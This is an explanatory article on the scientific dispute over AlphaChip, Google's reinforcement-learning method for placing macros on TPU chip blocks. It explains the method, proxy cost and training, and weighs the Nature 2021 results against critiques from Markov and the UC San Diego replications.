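# The AlphaChip dispute: did reinforcement learning lay out Google's TPUs better than existing methods?

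## Macro placement and how a chip layout is judged

AlphaChip is a machine-learning program from Google that decides where the large components of a computer chip should go. Mirhoseini, Goldie and colleagues described it in *A graph placement methodology for fast chip design* (*Nature*, 2021). They reported that it produced layouts in under six hours that matched or beat those of human engineers, and that Google had used its layouts in a Tensor Processing Unit (TPU), the company's own chip for training and running AI models. But an unpublished 2022 study by another team inside Google, and replications in 2023 and 2025 by researchers at the University of California, San Diego, found that older methods do as well or better with far less computation. Mirhoseini, Goldie and colleagues reject these findings. The dispute matters outside chip engineering because AI runs on these chips. Mirhoseini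 and colleagues expected AI-designed hardware to speed up AI, which would then design better hardware, and AlphaChip is an early case in which a company reported part of that loop at work in a real product.

### From circuit description to factory

Engineers write a description of what a chip should do in a hardware language, and a synthesis program translates it into logic components and the connections among them. The result is a netlist, which lists the components and the nets, or sets of pins that must be wired together. It does not specify where the components go. Most components are standard cells, which are small logic gates such as NAND or XOR. The rest are macros, much larger ready-made blocks, most of which are memory arrays.

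Engineers split a chip into dozens of blocks, such as a memory subsystem or a compute unit, and lay out each one separately. The TPU blocks in the *Nature* paper each hold up to a few hundred macros and millions of standard cells. Ariane, an open-source processor core that both sides use as a test, is smaller. The version in *An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement* (Cheng, Kahng and colleagues, 2025), the later of the two San Diego studies, has 133 macros of the same size and roughly 100,000 standard cells. Engineers can build the same circuit at different process nodes, which are manufacturing generations labeled 45nm, 12nm, 7nm and so on. The node determines how small the cells are and how much wiring fits above them.

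Physical design turns the netlist into geometry. Li, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *OpenLayout*, divide it into five steps:

1. Floorplanning sets the usable area, the positions of the outer pins and the regions for large components.
2. Power planning lays a mesh of supply wires across that area.
3. Placement gives every component a legal position.
4. Clock tree synthesis builds the network that carries the clock signal to all the storage elements at nearly the same moment.
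5. Routing draws the remaining wires on stacked layers of metal.

Engineers then run final checks for timing and for violations of the factory's design rules before the company sends the design out for manufacture, a step called tape-out.

Macro placement comes between the first step and the third. In most of the tests in this dispute, some method fixes the positions of the macros, and a commercial program then places the standard cells around them and carries out the remaining steps. Macro positions matter because the later steps have to work with the room that is left. Standard cells cannot use the space a macro occupies, so a bad arrangement squeezes them into narrow channels and forces wires to take longer routes.

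### What makes a layout good

Wire length is the usual starting point, since longer wires slow signals down and use more power. Wires on a chip run horizontally and vertically, so the shortest connection between two pins has length |x1 − x2| + |y1 − y2|. Half-perimeter wirelength (HPWL) extends this to nets with any number of pins. Draw the smallest upright rectangle around the pins and add its width to its height:

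HPWL = (max x − min x) + (max y − min y)

Take a net with pins at (1,2), (4,6) and (3,3). The x coordinates run from 1 to 4 and the y coordinates from 2 to 6, so the estimate is 3 + 4 = 7. The pin at (3,3) lies inside the rectangle and adds nothing. A real wire can achieve this length by running from (1,2) to (3,3) and on to (4,6). With four or more pins, the estimate can be too low. For pins at the corners of a square with sides of length 1, it gives 2, but any wire joining all four must have a length of at least 3. Google's version therefore multiplies the estimate for each net by a factor that grows with the number of pins. A placer (a placement program) adds up the estimates for all the nets in the block and tries to make the sum small.

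Doubling every coordinate doubles the sum, so scale doesn't change which of two layouts has the smaller sum. In *Reevaluating Google's Reinforcement Learning for IC Macro Placement*, Markov (2024) uses this property to answer the objection that tests on circuits that researchers released in 2004 are out of date. Markov, a chip-design researcher, is a party to the dispute because he co-wrote the internal Google study.

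Minimizing wire length alone would pile all the components up in one spot and make the layout useless, so a layout is also judged on density and congestion. Density is the share of a small patch of the block that components cover. A value above 1 means that some components overlap, and Google's method caps density at 0.6. Congestion compares the wires that need to cross a patch with the room for wires there. If there isn't enough room, the router has to take detours or fails altogether. Mirhoseini and colleagues consider a layout unusable if horizontal or vertical congestion exceeds 1%.

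Power is the electricity the block consumes. Area is less informative than it sounds, because the block's outline is fixed in advance and macros do not shrink. Only the total area of the standard cells can still change, as the tools insert extra cells or swap in larger ones to speed up slow signals.

Timing is the hardest of these to get right. A signal has to travel from one storage element to the next within one tick of the clock, and slack is the time it has to spare. Suppose the clock ticks every 1,300 picoseconds and three signal paths take 1,400, 1,340 and 1,310. Their slacks are −100, −40 and −10. The worst negative slack is −100 picoseconds, and the total negative slack, the sum of the negative slacks, is −150. (Google's paper prints such figures without the minus sign.) Small misses early in the process are tolerable because later steps can repair them, but how small they must be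 is a matter of judgement. The *Nature* paper sets the limit at about 150 picoseconds. *Chip Placement with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, an earlier preprint by the same team (Mirhoseini, Goldie and colleagues, 2020), set it at about 100. Markov notes that both slack measures vary a great deal between runs of the same method, whereas wirelength and power, which are sums over the whole block, vary little.

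No formula combines all these measures into one score. Mirhoseini and colleagues treat timing and congestion as limits a layout must stay within, and wirelength, power and area as quantities to reduce. One layout can easily have shorter wires but worse timing than another, and which is better then depends on what the chip is for.

### Why every placer works from an estimate

The true values of these measures are known only after routing. Timing depends on which wires run directly, which take a detour, and which run close enough together to disturb each other, and routing determines all of this. Google's engineers waited up to 72 hours for commercial tools to evaluate one layout. *PPAPlace* (Chen and Han, 2026) reports that final figures took 3.7 hours on average across ten open circuits, most of them much smaller than a TPU block, while half-perimeter wirelength took less than 0.01 hours.

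A search method has to score thousands of layouts, and reinforcement learning needs tens of thousands. At 3.7 hours each, evaluating ten thousand layouts one after another would take more than four years. So every placer minimises a substitute that is quicker to compute, nearly always based mainly on wirelength, in the hope that the real measures will improve too. Google's substitute is a weighted sum called the proxy cost.

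Estimated wirelength predicts the final length of the wires well, but it predicts timing poorly. *Benchmarking End-To-End Performance of AI-Based Chip Placement Algorithms* (2024), a comparison on open circuits, found a very strong correlation between half-perimeter wirelength over all nets and wire length after routing. Chen and Han tested timing by making 20 layouts of each of their ten circuits and running all 200 through to the end. For each circuit, they ranked the layouts from best to worst by estimated wirelength and by final worst slack. The rank correlation averaged −0.03 and was negative on five of the ten circuits. Ranking the layouts by a timing check after a first, coarse round of routing raised the average to 0.86, but the check took about 12 minutes per layout.

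All 20 layouts of a circuit came from one program under different settings, so they probably differ less than the layouts of rival methods would, which tends to lower correlations. Even so, the result casts doubt on Google's stated reason for using wirelength, that it correlates with power and timing. It also means that a method can score better on the estimate but produce a worse finished block, so comparisons in this dispute depend heavily on the stage at which the researchers measured.

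### Placement before 2021

For a long time engineers placed macros by hand around the edge of the block, leaving the middle free for standard cells. McLellan (2020), in *Innovus Mixed Placer*, an article for the design-software company Cadence, explains that this stopped working well once blocks held hundreds of memories, because pinning them all to the edge forces long wires. Estimates of the labour differ widely. Mirhoseini and colleagues write of months of iteration. McLellan cites a floorplan at the chipmaker Broadcom that took a little over two engineer-days and a week of computing. The human experts in the study by Cheng and colleagues needed less than 12 hours per design. Claims that a method is "faster than humans" are hard to assess because these figures measure different jobs. Google's figure of months covers many rounds of feedback on a production chip, while the 12-hour figure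 covers a single test layout.

Simulated annealing, which dates from the 1980s, was the dominant automatic method until the mid-1990s. The program starts from some layout and repeatedly makes a small random change, such as swapping two macros or shifting one. If the cost falls, it keeps the change. If the cost rises by an amount d, it may still keep the change. In the standard version it does so with probability e^(−d/T), where T is a "temperature" that the program gradually lowers. With d = 1, it keeps 37% of such harmful changes at a temperature of 1 and fewer than 1% at a temperature of 0.2. Accepting harmful changes early on lets the search escape layouts that are better than similar ones but not the best overall. Annealing works with any cost that a computer can calculate, but it is slow on big problems; Markov puts its comfortable range at up to 100,000 movable components. Mirhoseini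 and colleagues dismiss it as too slow for modern chips, whose netlists run to millions of components. This objection is weaker for the task in dispute, where annealing, like Google's own method, moves only the few hundred macros and another routine places the standard cells, grouped into clusters.

Partitioning methods cut the netlist into parts with as few nets as possible running between them, assign each part to a region of the block, and repeat the process inside each region. This is fast even on huge netlists. But minimizing cut nets is not quite the same as minimizing wire length, and later steps can't fully correct a poor early cut.

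Analytical placers, which took the lead in the 2000s, move everything at once. They treat positions as continuous numbers and minimise

W + λD

where W is a smooth approximation of total wirelength and D is a penalty for crowding. While the weight λ is small, connected components bunch together; as the program raises λ, they spread out until they hardly overlap. Because both terms are smooth, calculus gives the direction in which each component should move. RePlAce, an academic program from San Diego, models every component as an electric charge proportional to its area, so that large components repel each other strongly. Its developers include Cheng and Kahng, who later led the replications of Google's work, so one of the methods in the contest is their own.

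Mirhoseini and colleagues acknowledge that analytical placers were the leading approach before theirs. They object that these programs can optimise only smooth functions, so they cannot directly optimise congestion or timing. They also argue that macros are too large for techniques that treat components as points. But RePlAce had an optional timing-driven mode, which Google left off in its comparison.

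Commercial software also places macros automatically. Cadence has included the Concurrent Macro Placer (CMP) in its Innovus design suite since 2019, two years before the *Nature* paper. CMP places macros and standard cells together, so a macro can sit in the middle of the block with cells on all four sides if that shortens the wires. McLellan reports that in the Broadcom example, Cadence's software took under four hours and produced a better layout than the manual one. This is a vendor's account of a single design, but it does show that automatic macro placement was on sale, with at least one satisfied customer, when Mirhoseini and colleagues wrote that floorplanning had "defied automation". The *Nature* paper compares its method with RePlAce, annealing and human engineers, but not with CMP. Licence terms can make it awkward to publish comparisons with commercial tools.

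### Reinforcement learning

Unlike these families of methods, Google's uses reinforcement learning, in which a program (the agent) improves by trial and error. At each step the agent picks one of the actions available in its current situation (the state), and at some point it receives a number (the reward) that measures how well it did. A neural network called the policy assigns a probability to each action in each state. Training adjusts the network over many rounds so that actions that led to high rewards become more likely. Programs learn to play board games this way, and Mirhoseini and colleagues describe chip layout as a similar game. The state is a partly filled block, each action places the next macro on a grid, and the reward arrives only after the last macro, when the program estimates the quality of the whole layout. A thousand clusters of components on a grid of a thousand cells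 allow more than 10^2,500 arrangements, compared with about 10^360 for the board game Go.

Annealing also searches by trial and error, but each run produces only a layout, and the search starts from scratch on the next block. A reinforcement-learning run also produces a trained network that engineers can reuse. The *Nature* paper rests much of its case on the claim that a network trained on many blocks should lay out a new one faster and better. Markov accepts that this prior training saves time, but argues that it improves layouts only when the network was trained on earlier versions of nearly the same design.

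## How Google's reinforcement-learning placer works

Google's placer trains its neural network by laying out the same block thousands of times. Each attempt, from empty block to scored layout, is called an episode. In an episode, the network places the macros, a simpler routine places clusters of standard cells, and the placer scores the layout with a fast formula. A commercial program places the individual standard cells only after training has ended and the macro positions are final.

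### Preparing the block

A TPU block has too many standard cells to place afresh in every episode, so Google first groups them with hMETIS, a netlist-partitioning program. hMETIS merges connected components until the netlist is small, divides the result, then undoes the merging in stages, improving the boundaries each time. Mirhoseini and colleagues reduce millions of cells to a few thousand clusters this way. In the 7nm version of Ariane that Google released, Cheng and colleagues count 799 clusters for about 83,000 cells, or roughly 100 cells per cluster. The placer then treats each cluster as a single object, with all its wires starting at its centre. In *That Chip Has Sailed*, a reply to their critics, Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean (2024) add that they used a rough placement from the synthesis step to even out the cluster sizes, which the *Nature* paper does not mention.

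The program then turns the netlist into a graph whose nodes are the macros and the clusters. The strength of the link between two nodes depends on their register distance, the number of storage elements a signal passes on its way from one to the other. The link has weight 1 at distance 0 and half as much with each further step, so 1/16 at distance 4. Beyond that there is no link. (The code that Google released in 2022 counts only direct connections.)

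Lastly, the program lays a grid over the block, because the network needs a finite list of positions to choose from. It compares grids of up to 128 rows and 128 columns and ranks them by how much space they would waste. Mirhoseini and colleagues used about 30 rows and 30 columns on average, or about 900 cells, although elsewhere in the paper they mention a few thousand.

### One episode

The network places macros from largest to smallest, because a large macro placed late may not fit. Among macros of equal size, the order follows the connections in the circuit, which helps the network learn to put connected macros near each other.

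For each macro, the network gives every grid cell a probability. Many of these cells are illegal because the macro would overlap another one or push the density above the cap of 0.6. Strips that engineers have reserved, such as those for clock wiring, count as full from the start. The program computes a mask, with a 1 for each legal cell and a 0 for each illegal one, multiplies the probabilities by it, and rescales the results to sum to 1. Suppose there were only four cells, with probabilities 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and the macro did not fit in the first. The mask would set the first probability to zero, and rescaling would change the other three to 0.5, 0.33 and 0.17. The program then draws a cell at random according to the new probabilities and centres the macro on it.

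Mirhoseini and colleagues acknowledge that the underlying placement problem is a single decision with a single reward. They split it into a sequence of moves because constraints are easier to enforce one macro at a time, as the mask does. Even with the mask, earlier macros can leave a later one without a legal cell. In a benchmark version of the released code, an infeasible layout receives a fixed reward of −1, according to the Farama Foundation's documentation, *CircuitTraining Ariane v0*.

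Once the last macro is down, a force-directed routine places the clusters. It treats each connection as a spring, so connected objects pull on each other harder the further apart they are. Overlapping objects push each other away. Google had released this routine only as a compiled program, so Cheng, Kahng and colleagues reconstructed the details in *Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement* (2023), the earlier of the two San Diego studies. All clusters start in the middle of the block. In each round, the routine adds up the forces on every cluster and moves it in the direction of the total, while the macros stay fixed. To keep the clusters from swinging back and forth, the routine moves each one no further in a round than the longer side of the block divided by the number of rounds.

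### The proxy cost

The program can now score the layout:

proxy cost = wirelength + λ × congestion + γ × density

The reward is the negative of this cost, so a higher reward means a cheaper layout.

Each of the three parts is a number without units. For wirelength, the program divides each net's half-perimeter estimate by the width plus the height of the block, then averages over all nets. A value of 0.1 means that the box around a typical net is about a tenth as wide and high as the block. For density, the program averages the densest tenth of the grid cells. For congestion, it draws a simple route for each net, such as an L between two points, and adds up how much of the wiring capacity the routes and the macros use in each grid cell. It then smooths these values and averages the highest 10% in the *Nature* paper, or the highest 5% in the released code. Averaging only the worst cells makes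 sense because one congested spot can ruin a block that is otherwise half empty.

A layout of Ariane from the later San Diego study shows how the parts combine. Cheng and colleagues trained the released code from scratch on a 45nm version and obtained a wirelength of 0.102, a density of 0.518 and a congestion of 0.973. With both weights at 0.5, the proxy cost is

0.102 + 0.5 × 0.518 + 0.5 × 0.973 = 0.848

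Wirelength accounts for only 12% of this total. The *Nature* paper gives both weights as 0.01, but Google engineers advised the San Diego group to use 0.5. At 0.01, the same layout's total would be 0.117, and wirelength would make up 87% of it. The weights therefore change what the network is trained to improve. Mirhoseini and colleagues tested the effect on one TPU block by gradually raising the congestion weight. Congestion fell up to a point while the wires grew longer, and they found the best balance at 0.1.

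The proxy cost includes no timing analysis. The program never follows a signal path or compares a delay with the clock period, so two layouts with the same score can differ widely in slack. In defense of the proxy cost, Mirhoseini and colleagues point to the correlation between wirelength and timing, and to their finished layouts, which met the timing requirements. They also observe that the trained network tends to place macros on the same data path close together, which shortens the paths that matter. Markov, in *Reevaluating Google’s Reinforcement Learning for IC Macro Placement*, argues that any gain in slack must come from later steps that don't use reinforcement learning. He is right that the network receives no direct information about timing during training, but his conclusion goes somewhat too far, since the macro positions limit what the later steps can do.

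### The neural networks

A network that works on many blocks needs each block described in a standard form, however many macros it has. Google produces this description with a graph neural network, which computes a list of numbers for each node of a graph from the node and its neighbours. Google named its version Edge-GNN because it also computes a list for each edge, or link between two nodes.

Each node i starts with a list v_i of 32 numbers, which the network computes from the node's type, width, height and position. The network then repeats two updates. First, it computes a new list for each edge from the two nodes at its ends and the weight w_ij of the link:

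e_ij = fc(v_i, v_j, w_ij)

Here fc is a fully connected layer, a small trainable function that takes in 32 + 32 + 1 = 65 numbers and gives out 32. Second, each node takes the average of its edges:

v_i = mean of e_ij over all neighbours j

After one round, a node's list reflects its direct neighbours, after two rounds it also reflects their neighbours, and so on. Macros on the same data path share many neighbours, so they end up with similar lists. Mirhoseini and colleagues hypothesise that this is why the network places such macros together.

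The average over all edges serves as a summary of the whole block. The program joins it to the list for the macro it is about to place and to some general facts, such as the wiring capacity of the process node and the size of the grid. Two further networks work from this combined description:

- The policy network turns it into a map of probabilities. It starts from a coarse 4 × 4 map and doubles the resolution five times, up to 128 × 128. If the block's grid is smaller, the mask blocks the unused part. With 30 rows and columns, about 5% of the map is in use.
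- The value network estimates the reward that the episode will end with. It places nothing and serves only for training.

### How the policy improves

The goal of training is a high average reward. For a set G of K netlists and a policy with adjustable numbers θ, Mirhoseini and colleagues write it as

J(θ, G) = (1/K) × Σ E[R]

where E[R] is the expected reward for one netlist when the policy lays it out, and the sum runs over all K netlists. In fine-tuning on a single block, K is 1.

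The reward arrives only after the last macro is placed, so it is hard to tell which of a hundred or more moves were responsible for it. The value network helps by predicting the final reward. If it predicts −0.90 and the layout receives −0.848, the result is about 0.05 better than predicted. This difference is the advantage, A. Training raises the probability of moves with a positive advantage and lowers the probability of moves with a negative one.

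Large changes are risky, since one lucky layout could push the policy in a bad direction. Google uses proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard algorithm from 2017 that limits how much the policy gains from any one update. Let r be the probability of a move under the new policy divided by its probability under the old one. PPO maximises the average, over all moves, of

min( r × A, clip(r, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A )

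The clip function replaces r with the nearest value in the range from 1 − ε to 1 + ε. For example, if ε = 0.2 and the new policy raises the probability of a move with an advantage of 1 from 0.10 to 0.15, then r = 1.5, but the formula counts only 1.2. Raising the probability beyond 0.12 therefore brings no further benefit in this update. If the move had an advantage of −1 instead, lowering its probability below 0.08 would bring no further benefit. The policy can still change a lot, but only over many updates, each based on new layouts.

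Collectors play episodes with a copy of the current policy and store the results, while graphics processors (GPUs) use these results to update the networks. Goldie and colleagues report using 512 collectors and 16 GPUs for the *Nature* paper. Cheng and colleagues note that it is unclear from the paper how many machines the collectors ran on. In slides for ISPD, a conference on physical design, Groeneveld estimated that six hours of training amounts to about 25,000 iterations of roughly a second each.

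### Pre-training and fine-tuning

The method described so far can work with a single block, but Google's case for it depends on reusing the trained network on new blocks. To find an architecture that could do this, Mirhoseini and colleagues first trained networks, without reinforcement learning, to predict the reward of a layout. They used 10,000 layouts, 2,000 for each of five TPU blocks, taken from different stages of earlier training runs so that they ranged from nearly random to good. They reasoned that a network that cannot predict rewards for layouts of an unfamiliar block is unlikely to produce good ones, and that testing prediction takes much less computation than a full training run. This work produced the Edge-GNN architecture. They then removed its last layer, which made the prediction, and used the rest to describe blocks for the policy and value networks.

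Pre-training uses reinforcement learning on many blocks at once. For its main results, Google pre-trained on 20 TPU blocks for 48 hours, with one GPU and ten CPUs per block. Engineers can apply the resulting policy to a new block without further training, which Mirhoseini and colleagues call zero-shot placement, and get a layout in less than a second. They can also fine-tune the policy by continuing the training on the new block alone. Google did this for up to six hours on 16 GPUs and 160 CPUs, and stopped early if two hours passed without an improvement of at least 0.5%.

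The *Nature* paper supports the value of pre-training with three comparisons:

- **Fine-tuning against training from scratch.** On four TPU blocks and Ariane, 12 hours of fine-tuning gave a lower cost than 24 hours of training from scratch. The pre-training set left out the block under test each time.
- **Speed on Ariane.** The pre-trained policy started at a lower cost and settled more than 30 hours sooner. Goldie and colleagues summarise the same curves by saying that the untrained policy took 48 hours to approach what the pre-trained one reached in 6.
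- **Number of training blocks.** Mirhoseini and colleagues pre-trained on 2, 5 and 20 blocks and tested each policy on one further TPU block. More blocks gave lower costs, both zero-shot and after equal amounts of fine-tuning. The policy with only two training blocks soon began to overfit: it kept adapting to those two and got worse on the test block.

These results are good evidence that what the network learns on some blocks helps it place others. But all three comparisons measure only the proxy cost. As Cheng and colleagues point out, the paper does not show that pre-training improves wirelength, timing or power in the finished block. The third comparison also uses a single test block, so it cannot show how much the benefit varies between blocks.

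Markov objects that the claim of "under six hours" leaves out pre-training, a stage that older methods don't have. The *Nature* paper counts one GPU as ten processors, which puts a full fine-tuning run at 1,920 processor-hours. By the same rule, pre-training for 48 hours on 20 GPUs and 200 processors comes to 19,200 processor-hours, ten times as much. Spread over ten new blocks, pre-training would double the computation for each; spread over a hundred, it would add only a tenth. So the objection is strong for someone laying out one chip, but much weaker for a company that designs a new one every year or two, provided that the old policy still works on the new blocks.

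After training, a short clean-up step moves each macro to the nearest position that lines up with the power wiring. The policy does not decide whether to flip a macro. For production chips, Google at first added a round of simulated annealing, partly to choose these orientations. This shortened the wires by about 1% on average. Google later replaced it with a simpler routine that takes a few minutes.

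### Disputed design choices

Markov argues that several parts of this design were known to be weak before anyone tested it. His first example is that it places macros one by one, which he calls one of the simplest approaches in the field. Unlike annealing and analytical placers, Google's policy cannot move a macro again during an episode, even if its position turns out to be wrong once later macros are placed.

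The case for Google's approach is that the policy chooses each position using a description of the block that includes the macros it has yet to place, and that it has been trained on the results of thousands of earlier episodes. If a bad position for the third macro leads to low rewards, the policy learns to avoid it in later episodes. Correcting mistakes between episodes rather than within them can work, but it requires a great many layouts. Mirhoseini and colleagues also considered letting the network choose the order of the macros, but decided against it because the number of possible moves would grow considerably and the fixed order worked in practice.

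The coarse grid is harder to defend. If a block is 3,000 micrometres wide and its grid has 30 columns, each cell is 100 micrometres wide. Two macros 110 micrometres wide would overlap in neighbouring cells, so their centres must be 200 micrometres apart, leaving a gap of 90. Such gaps lengthen the wires and break up the space for standard cells. Markov cites a result from the internal Google study on IBM10, a public test circuit. Google's method produced a wirelength of 44.1, 60% more than the 27.5 from RePlAce, which has no such grid. The two programs differ in many other ways, so the grid may not explain the whole difference, and IBM10 is a demanding case with little free space and macros of many sizes.

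Google chooses the rows and columns to limit this waste. This should work best when all macros are the same size, as in Ariane, because one spacing then suits them all. When sizes vary widely, any spacing will fit some macros badly. A finer grid would help, but it would also give the policy more positions to choose from, and Markov doubts that the method could handle large circuits without a coarse grid. In the 2020 preprint, Mirhoseini and colleagues listed the choice of rows and columns, the clustering and the order of the macros among the things they could still improve.

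Markov objects that clustering with hMETIS brings back the known weakness of partitioning methods, which minimise the number of cut nets instead of wire length. Those methods refined the layout gradually, while Google's policy places all macros against one fixed set of clusters. Mirhoseini and colleagues answer that clustering saves time and can also prevent mistakes, for instance by keeping the parts of a timing path together. They report that RePlAce, too, gave better results when they supplied it with clusters. Markov replies that RePlAce's designers never intended it for clustered netlists. Clustering errors do limited damage, because the clusters are used only to compute the reward and the commercial program later places every cell individually. But a misleading reward can lead the policy to put macros in the wrong positions, and the macros do not move afterwards.

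The two sides nearly agree about the force-directed routine. Markov describes it as a 1980s technique that leaves much room for improvement. The preprint had already named RePlAce and DREAMPlace, a fast analytical placer that runs on GPUs, as more accurate ways to place the standard cells. More accurate placement would give the policy a clearer signal. Goldie and colleagues now recommend DREAMPlace for this step and say they provide the old routine only so that others can reproduce the published method.

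Goldie and colleagues do not answer the objections to the grid or to one-by-one placement in detail. Their general reply is that Markov concludes the method does not work because he thinks it should not. They have a point, since a method with crude parts can still outperform others if it searches well enough, and only measurements on finished blocks can show whether it does. But if the objections are right, the method should struggle on blocks with little free space and macros of many sizes, which researchers can test.

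## The results Google published in Nature in 2021

The main experiment in the *Nature* paper compares how Google's learning system, Google's chip engineers and RePlAce place the macros of five TPU blocks. It supports the abstract's claim that, in under six hours, Google's method produces layouts "superior or comparable to those produced by humans in all key metrics", including power, performance and chip area. Cheng and colleagues and other critics later set out to check this claim.

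### How the comparison worked

The three methods differed only in how they placed the macros. Mirhoseini and colleagues explain in their 2020 preprint that they used a commercial tool at its default settings for the rest, and took wirelength, timing, area and power from it. The learning system and RePlAce minimise different cost functions, so a score on either function would have favoured the method built for it. This design is sensible, but the figures don't describe a finished block, because they were taken before the tool builds the clock tree and draws the final wires.

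Google trained the learning system on 20 other TPU blocks, then fine-tuned it on each of these five. The engineers' layouts came from a production team that had revised them over several weeks with feedback from a commercial tool. According to Slashdot's *Google Used Reinforcement Learning To Design Next-Gen AI Accelerator Chips*, the layouts belonged to the production design of a previous-generation TPU.

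Some of these details come from the preprint and may not match the *Nature* paper exactly. On the day the *Nature* paper appeared, Goldie and Mirhoseini added a note to their blog post about the preprint, *Chip Design with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020), saying that the paper's methods improve on the preprint's. The preprint's cost function, for example, has no density term, and density is only capped.

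### The scores on the five blocks

Each cell below lists the figures for the learning system, the engineers and RePlAce, in that order. Lower is better throughout, and the best of the three is in bold.

| Block | Worst slack (ps) | Total slack (ns) | Area (mm²) | Power (W) | Wirelength (m) | Horizontal congestion (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | **84** / 136 / 374 | **23.3** / 47.6 / 233.7 | 1.682 / **1.681** / 1.693 | **3.59** / 3.74 / 3.70 | 51.29 / **51.12** / 52.14 | 0.34 / **0.13** / 1.82 |
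| 2 | **59** / 75 / 97 | 170.0 / 98.1 / **6.6** | **0.695** / 0.830 / 0.786 | **3.13** / 3.56 / 3.52 | **59.11** / 62.92 / 61.07 | 0.45 / **0.23** / 1.58 |
| 3 | **11** / 18 / 193 | 2.2 / **0.2** / 3.9 | 0.868 / 0.870 / **0.867** | 1.38 / 1.42 / **1.36** | 20.80 / 20.74 / **18.84** | **0.04** / 0.22 / 0.19 |
| 4 | **52** / 58 / 58 | **0.7** / 17.9 / 11.2 | **0.943** / 0.948 / 0.944 | 2.21 / **2.17** / 2.21 | 28.50 / 29.16 / **27.37** | 0.03 / **0.00** / 0.03 |
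| 5 | **68** / 107 / 156 | 141.0 / **97.2** / 254.6 | **1.472** / 1.481 / 1.477 | 3.28 / **3.23** / 3.24 | 36.59 / 37.99 / **31.83** | 0.01 / **0.00** / 0.04 |

The learning system ranks first on worst slack for all five blocks. It also has the smallest area on three blocks, the best total slack on two, the lowest power on two and the shortest wires on one. Excluding congestion, it ranks first in 13 of the 25 comparisons, and the engineers and RePlAce rank first in six each. RePlAce has the shortest total wire length across the five blocks, at 191.3 metres, compared with 196.3 for the learning system and 201.9 for the engineers.

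The abstract compares the learning system with the engineers alone, and the system does better in 17 of those 25 comparisons. Where it loses on area, power or wirelength, it loses by less than 2%, so "comparable" is fair. Its losses on total slack, a measure of timing failures, are much larger. The learning system's figure is 73% larger than the engineers' on block 2, 45% larger on block 5, and 2.2 nanoseconds against 0.2 on block 3. Those results are hard to call comparable, and timing is part of what chip designers mean by performance.

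One layout of block 2 has the best figure for worst slack but the worst figure for total slack. No path in it misses the deadline by more than 59 picoseconds, but the misses add up to 170 nanoseconds, or 170,000 picoseconds, so at least 2,882 paths must be late. RePlAce's total of 6.6 nanoseconds could come from as few as 69 paths, the worst of them late by 97 picoseconds. Many small misses may or may not be easier to repair than a few large ones, depending on what the later steps can do with the block.

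Block 2 also accounts for most of the gains in area. The learning system's layout is 16% smaller than the engineers' on that block, while the two differ by less than 1% on the other four. The system also saves 12% of the power on block 2, three times its saving on any other block. The entire area difference must come from the standard cells, although Goldie and colleagues write that their method treats area as a hard constraint and does not optimise it. Something about block 2 let the commercial tool use far fewer or smaller cells, but outsiders can't find out what because the block's contents are confidential.

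### Why RePlAce's shorter wires did not count

Google rejected RePlAce layouts that broke its limits of 1% for congestion and about 150 picoseconds for worst slack. RePlAce's layout of block 1 broke both limits, its layout of block 2 broke only the congestion limit, and its layout of block 3 broke only the slack limit. Mirhoseini and colleagues had already called RePlAce's layouts of the same three blocks unusable in the preprint. On the other two blocks, RePlAce had shorter wires than the learning system, by 4% on block 4 and 13% on block 5, but worse slack on both measures.

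Such limits are reasonable, but the result depends on where they are set and what they measure. RePlAce's layout of block 5, at 156 picoseconds, is just over the timing limit. Under the preprint's stricter limit of about 100, the engineers' layout of block 1, at 136, would also have been in doubt. The timing limit applies only to the worst path, so RePlAce's layout of block 3 fails with a total slack of 3.9 nanoseconds, while the learning system's layout of block 2 passes with 170. RePlAce's layout of block 2 has by far the lowest total slack of the three layouts of that block, and it fails only because of congestion.

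### The separate test against simulated annealing

The main table does not include simulated annealing. Google compared it with the learning system only on the proxy measures, so there are no figures for power, area or slack, as Markov (2023) points out in *The False Dawn*, a longer version of his critique.

In the test described in the preprint, Mirhoseini and colleagues replaced only the neural network with an annealer and kept the clustered netlist, the cost function and the force-directed routine. They ran the annealer 128 times on each of the five blocks with different temperatures, random seeds and run lengths, and kept the run with the lowest cost. They chose the settings so that both methods used about the same processor time in simulation and examined a similar number of layouts. Annealing took 18 hours to converge, and the learning system took no more than six.

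Annealing did worse than the learning system on every block. Its wirelength was 2% higher on block 1 and 29% higher on block 3, with the others in between, and its congestion was 12% to 47% higher. The preprint reports average gaps of 14.4% for wirelength and 24.1% for congestion, though its table gives slightly larger ones. With congestion weighted at 0.01, as in the preprint, annealing's total cost works out to be 8% to 27% higher than the learning system's.

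Taking the best of 128 runs favours annealing, and the gaps are too consistent to be luck. The learning system minimised Google's cost function better than this particular annealer did, but it would not necessarily have produced better finished blocks, because that function doesn't include timing. Markov adds that the *Nature* paper does not describe how Google chose the annealer's starting positions, and a poor start slows an annealer down. A second team at Google soon argued that the annealer was weak in other ways.

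### What the reviewers asked for

*Nature*'s reviewers raised several of these points before publication. One reviewer was Andrew Kahng, who co-developed RePlAce and later helped lead the San Diego replications. In *For the Record*, a statement to colleagues, he says he was Reviewer 3 from November 2020 to March 2021.

According to the published file of reviews and replies, Reviewer 2 asked for results on the public benchmark suites from the field's conference placement contests, and called such tests standard practice. Kahng also asked for results on public circuits, in his case the set that researchers released in 2004. He asked at what stage of the commercial tool's run Google had measured the slack and congestion that ruled out three of RePlAce's five layouts, and whether Google had turned on RePlAce's timing-driven mode.

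The reviewers did not get the benchmarks. The published table contains only TPU blocks, and Ariane, the one public circuit in the paper, appears in the tests of pre-training. The reviewers received an assurance that nothing moved the macros after the learning system had placed them, which Markov takes as confirmation that the macros stayed on the coarse grid. With the second revision, in March 2021, Google's authors confirmed that the method had been used in the tape-out of a TPU and promised to make the code available on reasonable request.

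Kahng writes that he gave both of these some positive weight, and that the promise of code went beyond what chip-design papers usually offer. He then agreed to write a commentary for *Nature*, understanding that readers could see the reviews and that the authors had committed to releasing their code. The editor later told him that the authors had opted out of open peer review. Kahng attributed this to confidential material in their replies, and the review file was public by 22 April 2022. The code was released in January 2022, seven months after the paper, but a year after the paper's publication Kahng still found important preprocessing steps missing. He later retracted the commentary.

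Kahng's several roles give reasons both to doubt and to trust his judgment. The Register (2023), a technology news site, mentioned his work as a reviewer when it covered his group's challenge to the paper. Markov, another critic, wrote his doctoral thesis under Kahng in the 1990s. But in 2021, when Kahng had good reason to defend RePlAce, he instead wrote a commentary inviting others to look closely at the method that had apparently beaten it.

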